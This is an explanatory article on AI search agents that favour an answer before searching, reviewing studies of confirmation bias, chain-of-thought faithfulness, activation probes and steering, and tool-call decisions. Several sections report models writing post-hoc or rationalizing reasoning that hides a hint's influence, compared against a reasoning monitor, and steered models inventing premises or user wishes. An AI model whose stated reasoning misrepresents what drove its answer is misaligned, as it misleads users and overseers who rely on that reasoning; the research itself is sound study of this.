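# How AI agents settle on an answer before gathering evidence

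## What it means for an agent to commit first

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. When the agent receives a question, it calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and then either makes another call or answers. People use agents to research questions, trace software faults and check claims against documents. They rely on the answer because they assume the agent based it on the evidence it gathered.

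That assumption is sometimes wrong. An agent may favour an answer before its first search and then search for material that supports it. The output looks much the same either way, with queries, sources and a conclusion in the expected order. Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem, confirmation bias, since at least 1960. In 2023, AI researchers began testing a related question, whether the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes down has much to do with the answer it then gives.

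### The loop, and where a held answer enters it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a form that many agents still follow. Each step has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is free text in which the model works out what information it has and what it needs next. The action is a tool call; in the original experiments the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase within that page, or finish with an answer. The observation is what the tool returns. Software called the scaffold passes the calls and results between the model and the tools.

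A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings no feedback, but it enters the context, the accumulated text that the model reads before each step. A guess in the model's first thought therefore remains there with the documents when the model writes its fifth, and can influence every later action just as the documents can.

Searching does help agents avoid inventing facts or reasoning. Yao and colleagues sorted failures by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that reasoned without tools and none of the failures of the agent that searched. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of the agent's failures, against 16% for the model without tools, and the agent often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

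Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote collections of short documents about fictional people and events so that models could rely less on facts memorised in training. For one question, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, using at most three tool calls. Of the 20 documents in the collection, three support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, two support a wrong one, Maren Morrow, and fifteen support neither. In one logged run, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 searched for the symposium, the year and the word "director", and received three results, each with a title and a short snippet of text. The first snippet broke off after "Maren", the second broke off after "Ines", and the third was about somebody else. The agent opened the first document and then the second. That used up its calls, and it answered that the sources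 conflicted.

Suppose the same agent had started out favouring Morrow. Morrow would then be a held answer, meaning one the model favours before it has gathered evidence on the question. A held answer might come from training or from the user. Xiao and Yu produce the second kind by adding a line in which the user names a candidate, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. The held answer could change the run at several points. The agent might put Morrow's name in the query, which in a keyword search favours documents containing that name and could push the Ashdown document off a results page that shows only three. If both documents appeared in the results, the agent might still open only the one about Morrow. It might open both and dismiss the Ashdown document as an error. Or it might stop after the first document even though it had a call left. All of these runs end with the same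 wrong name, so scoring only the final answer cannot distinguish them, even though they need different fixes.

### Three conditions for premature commitment

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve the term "premature commitment" for early settling that forecloses useful revision. To recognise such a case from outside, an observer has to establish three things:

1. The agent holds an answer before it has gathered evidence on the question.
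2. The held answer changes which evidence the agent seeks, or how much weight the agent gives to what it finds.
3. The final answer responds too little to the evidence, including evidence within easy reach that the agent passed over because of the answer it held.

Holding an answer early does no harm by itself. A capable model could answer many questions without its tools (its closed-book answer). Yao and colleagues used this in one arrangement, where the model first answered each question repeatedly without tools, and the agent searched only if the most common answer got less than half the votes. On Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the combination reached 64.6% accuracy, against 60.9% for the searching agent alone and 60.4% for the vote alone. On HotpotQA, the combination reached 34.2%, against 27.4% for the agent and 33.4% for the vote.

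In that arrangement, the answer the agent already held affected which evidence it sought, since it determined whether the agent searched at all, and accuracy still rose. Commitment is premature when the agent fails to respond to evidence. The voting rule can also lead to this failure, because when most votes go to the same wrong answer, the agent doesn't search and the mistake stands.

Early settling also doesn't show whether the answer is right. Mehta and Datta ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, and compared the model's internal activations across runs at the fourth step. High similarity indicates that the runs have converged. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.932 on questions where it was nearly always wrong and mostly gave the same answer, a difference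 well within chance. Much of the link between convergence and steady behaviour arose because the runs had retrieved similar documents, and it is reasonable for an agent to settle by the fourth step if it has already read the decisive page.

### How far evidence should move an answer

To call a response "too little" one needs a standard for the right amount. Bayes' rule supplies it, and in odds form it takes a single multiplication:

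posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | answer right) / P(evidence | answer wrong)

The prior odds are the chance that the held answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, before the new evidence comes in. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this evidence if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

Suppose an agent's first answer has a probability of 0.80, and the agent then opens a document that is ten times as likely to exist if that answer is wrong as if it is right. The prior odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying by one tenth gives 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.29. The agent should now think its first answer is probably wrong, and it should switch if there is only one serious rival.

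With a prior of 0.99 the same document has a very different effect. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to 9.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. The agent should be less sure than before, and it should keep its answer. A second document of equal strength, provided it is independent of the first, would bring the probability to just under one half, and a third would bring it to about 0.09. (Two web pages that copy from one source count as one document.)

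An agent that keeps its first answer despite contrary evidence is therefore not necessarily biased. To tell whether the agent weighed the evidence properly, an observer would need to know how strong the evidence was and how much confidence the agent was entitled to at the start. In practice, much of the trouble comes from too much initial confidence. If a model acts 99% sure on questions where it is right only 80% of the time, it will keep answers it should have given up, even if it updates correctly on the evidence.

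### Confirmation bias in people

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to an existing belief, an expectation or a current hypothesis. Nickerson contrasts weighing evidence to reach a conclusion with building a case for a conclusion already drawn. A barrister builds a case deliberately, but psychologists generally use the term for people who do so without noticing, and it occurs even when they have no stake in the answer. This makes the concept easier to apply to software, because it doesn't require assuming that a language model has pride or wants to be right.

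The best-known experiment is by Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students had to discover it by writing down further sets of three numbers, each with a reason, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which is much broader than the rules 2, 4, 6 tends to suggest, such as numbers going up by two.

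Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. For every set that agreed with the reasons they had given, the successful students tried 1.79 that went against them, compared with 0.24 for the others. For 18 of the 22 unsuccessful students, the reason they gave for their first set became all or part of the rule they announced. After students were told that a rule was wrong, just over half of the sets they tried immediately afterwards still fitted it, and three students later announced the same rule again in different words.

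The successful students also guessed early. One first guessed that the rule was even numbers increasing in twos. Unlike most of the others, she then tested sequences that didn't fit her guess. The sequence 6, 4, 2 failed and 1, 17, 23 passed, and she found the right rule in nine minutes.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that it is often bad advice to tell investigators to test cases that do not fit their hypothesis. They describe what Wason's students did as a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where one expects to find the property. Wason designed his task so that this strategy would fail. The true rule was that the numbers increase, so a student who believed they had to go up by two, and tested only sets that did, would always hear "yes".

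Most real problems are different. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 have a disease, and that a doctor's rule picks out 10 people, 6 of them correctly. If the doctor does a positive test, examining someone the rule picked, the chance of exposing an error is 4 in 10. The other 90 people include 4 missed cases, so examining one of them exposes an error less than 5% of the time. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to prove the doctor wrong. In general, if a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are, and real cases make up a share p of the total, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error, a ratio that is large when real cases are rare. Klayman and Ha argue that people should choose the test most likely to show they are mistaken, which will often be one they expect their hypothesis to pass.

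A search agent that types its favoured answer into the query is running a positive test. The test is sound if a wrong answer would probably return nothing, or a page that contradicts it. It is weak in the Stellenbrook collection, where two documents wrongly name Morrow and a query with that name will tend to find them. A count of confirming queries therefore does not establish bias unless we also know what the same queries would have returned if the answer were false. This caveat applies to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven language models a version of Wason's task and found that all of them favoured confirming tests. The hidden rules were generally broad, like Wason's, and such tests reveal least when the rule is broad.

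Bias in weighing evidence is easier to detect than bias in seeking it. Nickerson describes a common error in which people consider only how well an observation fits their hypothesis and neglect how well it would fit the alternative. In terms of Bayes' rule, they use the numerator of the likelihood ratio and ignore the denominator. In some experiments, people guessed the mix of colours in a bag from a few beads. Drawing a bead of a given colour could raise their confidence in a working hypothesis even when that colour was equally likely under the alternative. The likelihood ratio in that case is 1, so their confidence should not have changed, whatever their prior.

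### Reasons that come after the answer

An agent that settled on an answer early still writes thoughts before it answers, and a reader will naturally take them for its reasons. In language models, this text is called the chain of thought, and it is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that it is sometimes unfaithful. Later that year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues set out to measure how much a model's answer depends on it.

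The researchers altered the model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If neither intervention changes the answer, the reasoning was probably post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the conclusion was already certain.

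The model had 175 billion parameters, and the eight tasks were multiple choice. On two sets of school science questions and one similar test, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easier science set with or without written reasoning, so there it mostly had its answer before it reasoned, and this didn't hurt its accuracy. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% when the model reasoned first. But how much the model needed the reasoning doesn't fully explain how much its answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the written steps added only about one percentage point of accuracy, yet the model's answers depended on them more than on any other task except AQuA.

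Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning written after the fact may still correctly describe how the model got its answer, and that reasoning that changes the answer may still leave something out. Their tests also involved no tools, so the chain of thought was the only text between question and answer. An agent also has retrieved documents, and an experimenter can test their influence in the same way, by removing or reversing a search result and checking whether the conclusion changes accordingly. Newer methods look for the decision in the model's activations before it has written any reasoning.

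## Decisions that can be read before the model reasons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes an activation, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long. Everything the model writes next depends on these activations, so if it already has an answer when it starts to reason, the activations at that point should contain information about that answer. To look for this information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from the activations. To test whether the model uses that information, they can steer the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations, and see whether its behaviour changes.

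### How a probe and a steering test work

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds, a difference-of-means probe. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the final colon, when the model had read the question but written nothing. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. Then they averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

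w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction that leads from typical "no" activations towards typical "yes" activations. For each of 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activation x pointed in that direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and "yes" questions averaged (3, 1) and "no" questions (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 0.93 and one of (1.2, 1) scores 0.77, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to end in "yes". Such rankings are usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, which is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

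A high AUC does not establish that the model uses the direction. The probe might have found some feature of the questions that merely goes along with the answers. To check, Cox and colleagues ran the model again and added a multiple of w to the activation at every token it wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". In the two-number example, an α of −1 turns (2.5, 1) into (0.5, 1), which scores only 0.45. If the model then switches to "no", the push has influenced its answer. But any large push may disrupt the model and leave it guessing, and a model guessing between two options will change its answer half the time. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random directions of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w is informative only to the extent that it flips more answers than this orthogonal baseline.

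### Answers that precede the reasoning

The table gives the AUC of the best probe for each model and task. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the written reasoning added on logical deduction.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sport | Logical deduction | Gain from reasoning on logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 | −0.2 |
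| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 | 10.2 |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, including the mistakes, so the probes weren't simply detecting the correct answer.

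Logical deduction was the main exception and the task where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to this task while they write. That explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, even though its answers there were the easiest to predict in advance. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict.

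A model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it in response to the reasoning. On the anachronism questions, replacing the model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed 2% to 14% of answers, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. Replacing it with a version edited to imply the opposite answer changed 52% to 78%. A useful hypothesis should be open to revision in this way, though changing the answer was a mistake here because the edited reasoning was wrong. On questions about social norms, the edited reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

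Steering along w flipped answers more often than the orthogonal baseline did for every model and task. As steering grew stronger, the baseline generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The gap was widest for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because the baseline flipped fewer of their answers.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the model's written reasoning tended either to invent a premise or to draw a conclusion that did not follow from true premises. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, and steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. Another question stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. The steered model repeated that they were, then answered that the statement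 was implausible.

In many flips, the model both invented premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning, and they rechecked a random sample of 200 cases. In the first round, GPT-5-mini found both faults in 108 of these, only invented premises in 47, and only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40. Reasoning with both faults also became more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that some flips came from general confusion. They add that they steered every token, including those that state the answer, so part of the effect may come from steering the final word directly.

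The results were also weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task.

### The decision to call a tool

An agent often has to decide first whether to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, where the available tools suit only some requests. Before the model wrote its first reasoning token, a probe could predict whether the run would end in a tool call. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

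The prediction became less reliable about 5% of the way into the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early prediction was wrong.

Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test set. At the strongest settings, steering towards a tool call flipped 79 of 100 GLM decisions on BFCL but 21 of 100 on When2Call. For Qwen on When2Call, the figure was 62 with reasoning on and 29 with it off. This difference is some evidence that the reasoning affects the decision, although a model that reasons also writes more tokens and so is steered more often. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions.

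In one example, a user asks Qwen to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the playback volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that the tool couldn't play music and told the user so. When steered towards calling the tool, it began with the same observation, but then considered whether the user might want the volume function. It concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call.

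GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared Qwen's reasoning with and without steering. They assigned the same category to 58 of the cases in which Qwen switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or wishes that the user never expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

When Qwen instead gave up a call it would otherwise have made, the most common change was longer and more hesitant reasoning. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether the search tool needed a state as well as a city, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and asked the user for more details. The difference between the two directions may arise partly because a model has to make up arguments to call an unsuitable tool but can avoid a call just by finding reasons for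 doubt.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced how the decision to call a tool forms. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so that any tool call starts at the first token. In coding requests, changing a single verb from "write" to "discuss" could switch the model from calling a tool to replying in text. They selected 300 pairs of prompts that showed this switch and computed the average difference in activation at one layer. Adding that difference at the last token of the prompt made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it removed every call on the "write"-type prompts.

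The same direction worked less often in realistic conditions. Gong and colleagues applied it midway through agent sessions from a telecoms benchmark, with 16 to 43 tools available and a long history of earlier steps. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text. Subtracting a random direction of the same length suppressed 1.5% of calls, and adding one produced no calls.

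Much of the model's tendency to call tools came from the fixed part of the prompt, which describes the tools and shows how to format a call. With that text, neutral coding requests had an average call probability of 0.85, and requests for analysis lowered it to 0.004. Without the formatting template, the model almost never called a tool. The prompt therefore makes calling a tool the default, and words such as "discuss" suppress it. An agent that searches immediately may be following this default, whether or not it has reached a conclusion about the question.

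### Needing a tool and calling one

If wording and format drive the decision, models should often call tools they don't need and skip tools they do need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question if at least one answer was wrong. Then they offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions, and recorded whether the model used them.

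The models' tool use did not match their need for it in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls 38.2% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call 39.0% of the time. Models skipped the search on 57% to 74% of the factual questions they could not answer reliably alone, giving an unreliable answer from memory when they could have looked for evidence.

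Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both probes were often accurate, though need was harder to decode on factual questions than on arithmetic. But the directions they learned were nearly perpendicular at the last token of the prompt, in the late layers that determine what the model writes next. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had correctly identified whether a tool was needed.

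Probes can also detect when larger models need a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 70 billion parameters on tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. Before the model wrote anything, their probe predicted which tasks it would fail without a tool, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. The models tended to call tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

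Both groups say that models know when they need a tool, which may be too strong. They labelled tasks by whether the model succeeded without one, and a probe could learn to recognise difficulty from the question itself. Long multiplications look hard, and many of the hardest factual questions in Sun and colleagues' tests concerned invented people and events. The signal is useful either way. When Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to follow the probe, its mismatches fell from 30.5% to 19.9% on new factual questions and from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems.

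### When reasoning changes the answer

Early answers appear in much larger models too, mainly on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU, multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, with GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions that need several steps. At successive points in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking a separate model to judge from the text alone whether the first model had settled on an answer. Their probe combined activations from all the tokens so far, because a linear probe on single tokens performed near chance.

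On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the separate model could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the separate model's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, 0.435 against 0.227, so the separate model lagged behind the probe even on hard questions. In a family of models based on DeepSeek-R1, the final answer was easier to predict at the start of the reasoning in larger models.

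In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below it. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction barely changed. But some early answers changed. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, the model first favored the answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the Python 3 answer. Reconsiderations and similar shifts in reasoning were about twice as frequent per step in responses where the probe was less confident.

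This pattern is not very worrying on easy questions. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence would have kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after writing down their first answer to a math problem. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of problems and located every point where the model reached a candidate answer. They called the text after the first candidate "reflection". More than 90% of the reflections reaffirmed the previous candidate, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

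These figures don't measure how often confirmation bias occurs. The 90% includes reflections that kept a correct answer, which is what a good check should do. The first candidate also came after some reasoning, and came later when the problem was harder. No outside information entered the context between candidates, whereas an agent that keeps searching may find a document that contradicts its current answer.

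### Answers that come from a hint

An early answer deserves less trust when it comes from a hint that experimenters put in the prompt to suggest an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and kept only cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

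Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could distinguish motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. This is well below the figures for tool calls, but the task is harder because the probe has to predict whether the hint will change the answer. The researchers also compared probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the complete reasoning and tried to judge whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. The early probe did about as well as the monitor, and a probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

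Another test used a probe to identify the hinted option from one of Qwen3-8B's middle layers. The probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the probe could also recover the hint when the model rejected it, so the hint's presence in the activations doesn't show that it decided the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering that could settle whether it did.

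### A final answer or just the next word

A probe that predicts the answer partway through the reasoning may be detecting a name the model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model about to write a name must have what it needs to produce that name in its activations. They set puzzles with several candidate answers and took the activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy in predicting the final answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 85.7%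 one token before.

The order reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The two tests used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

This objection applies more to some of the earlier results than to others. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded activations before any reasoning, when neither the answer nor the tool call came next. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, the very next token was the marker that opens a tool call, so the direction they found may represent only the start of a call, not an earlier judgement. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* covered the whole chain of thought and are more open to the objection, although the next word does not explain well why their confidence was high from the first step.

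The experiments all used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models. Most of these models are small. The experiments nearly always offered a short list of outcomes, such as yes or no, call or no call, or four options, which makes it easy to sort activations into groups. A research agent's answer, by contrast, can be any name, date or explanation.

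A probe for tool calls also wouldn't distinguish an agent that has no answer yet from one that has a firm answer and will use the search to support it. A search of the literature found no study that decodes an agent's final answer before its first retrieval. Mehta and Datta compared activations at the fourth step, when the agent already had documents in its context. A study could test for an earlier answer by training a probe on activations from before the first query, then changing the documents the agent retrieves and checking whether it still gives the predicted answer. For now, the evidence on whether search agents already hold an answer comes from their behaviour, and the simplest test is to take away the tools and ask the question.

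## Searching for what the model already knows

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that recent models could answer many questions meant to require a search without using any tools. They then restored the search tool but removed the documents that supported the right answers, and traced where the agents' queries came from. They conclude that agents mostly guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess, a habit they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. Their results are good evidence that agents depend on confirmation, but weaker evidence that agents refuse to give up an answer.

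### Answering without tools

The questions came from four test sets. BrowseComp questions have short answers that are easy to check but take a long search to find, because each question gives only indirect clues, and many of them. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level academic questions, and GAIA consists of general tasks that require tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, and Fan and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@4.

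Without tools, six models scored between 20.4% and 62.0% on four test sets, averaging 38.9% across the 24 combinations. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory, and tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 20.4% from memory, but tools added 49.4 points. On HLE, tools added less than ten points for three of the six models.

Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so a model that scores 44.5% could be right on between 11% and 44.5% of its individual attempts. A model that gives four different names, one of which happens to be right, gets credit for the question even though it doesn't favour any one answer. But a model that gives the same wrong name every time scores zero on that question, and that name could influence a search just as much as a right one. The closed-book score therefore measures what a model knows, and is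 only a rough guide to how often it favours one answer.

Smaller models remember much less. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested twelve systems built on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without tools, they almost always scored close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, but all of them could answer some HotpotQA questions from memory. When the researchers made every search return a false document, one GPT-5-mini agent still got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right. In those cases, the agent was right to keep a remembered answer that the documents contradicted.

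### Removing the supporting documents

For their second experiment, Fan and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus, where each question comes with labelled documents. They removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual and weren't told that documents were missing. The table gives pass@4 in percent.

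| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. An agent that kept its first answer would have scored about the same with or without the tool, because it wouldn't have needed the missing documents. Instead, the agents often failed to give answers that the same models could produce from memory. They may have given too much weight to the lack of evidence, rather than too little weight to evidence.

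Some loss of confidence was reasonable. Suppose a remembered answer has a 40% chance of being right, so the prior odds are 2 to 3. Suppose also that a thorough search would find no support for it 20% of the time if it is right and 95% of the time if it is wrong. If the search finds no support, multiplying the prior odds by 0.20/0.95 gives odds of about 0.14 to 1, or a probability of 12%. The agent should then doubt its answer, but if the search has turned up nothing better, that answer may still be the best guess available.

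The instructions about offering that guess differed between the two conditions. Models in the tool-free test had instructions to commit to their best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. The search agents' default prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the right name, found no support and declined to answer would count as a failure, even though it had followed its prompt. Fan and colleagues report only accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

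Rousseau and colleagues did separate refusals from wrong answers when they tested a similar condition, in which every search returned a document about a different question. The GPT-5 agents mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 tool calls. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning, mostly gave wrong answers. Its error rate rose from 19.5% with good documents to 79.2% with irrelevant ones. The collapse that Fan and colleagues observed could therefore be a mix of sensible refusals and bad guesses that varies between models.

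The hard negatives also make the result harder to interpret. An agent that replaced its remembered answer with a name from one of these documents was relying on what it retrieved, even though it misjudged the document. A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions in both conditions, remove the hard negatives as well, and record at each step whether the agent still favoured its closed-book answer.

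### Tracing the queries

Fan and colleagues also looked at where the key information in each query first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that was in the model's own reasoning and retrieval-originated if it was in the search results. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. The share grew as the search went on and passed 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a news report on the study, puts the final share at 70% to 80%, based on the paper's chart.

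This alone doesn't establish bias. BrowseComp questions describe their target without naming it, so the agent has to propose candidates, and even one that tries ten and drops nine will produce many model-originated queries. Repeatedly returning to a candidate that had already failed would be stronger evidence of bias. Fan and colleagues say that agents often just rephrase a query after a failed search, but they don't give a rate.

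Their figures on the use of evidence are more worrying. After a search returned evidence for the right answer, they checked whether that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. It did 24.7% of the time for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since an agent could return to a document after more than three rounds. Even so, these agents often did not visibly use helpful evidence they had already retrieved.

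### Questions about recent facts

To test search without help from memory, Fan and colleagues wrote a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They drew events from six regularly updated sources, covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. In one sample question, the agent has to find the title of a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

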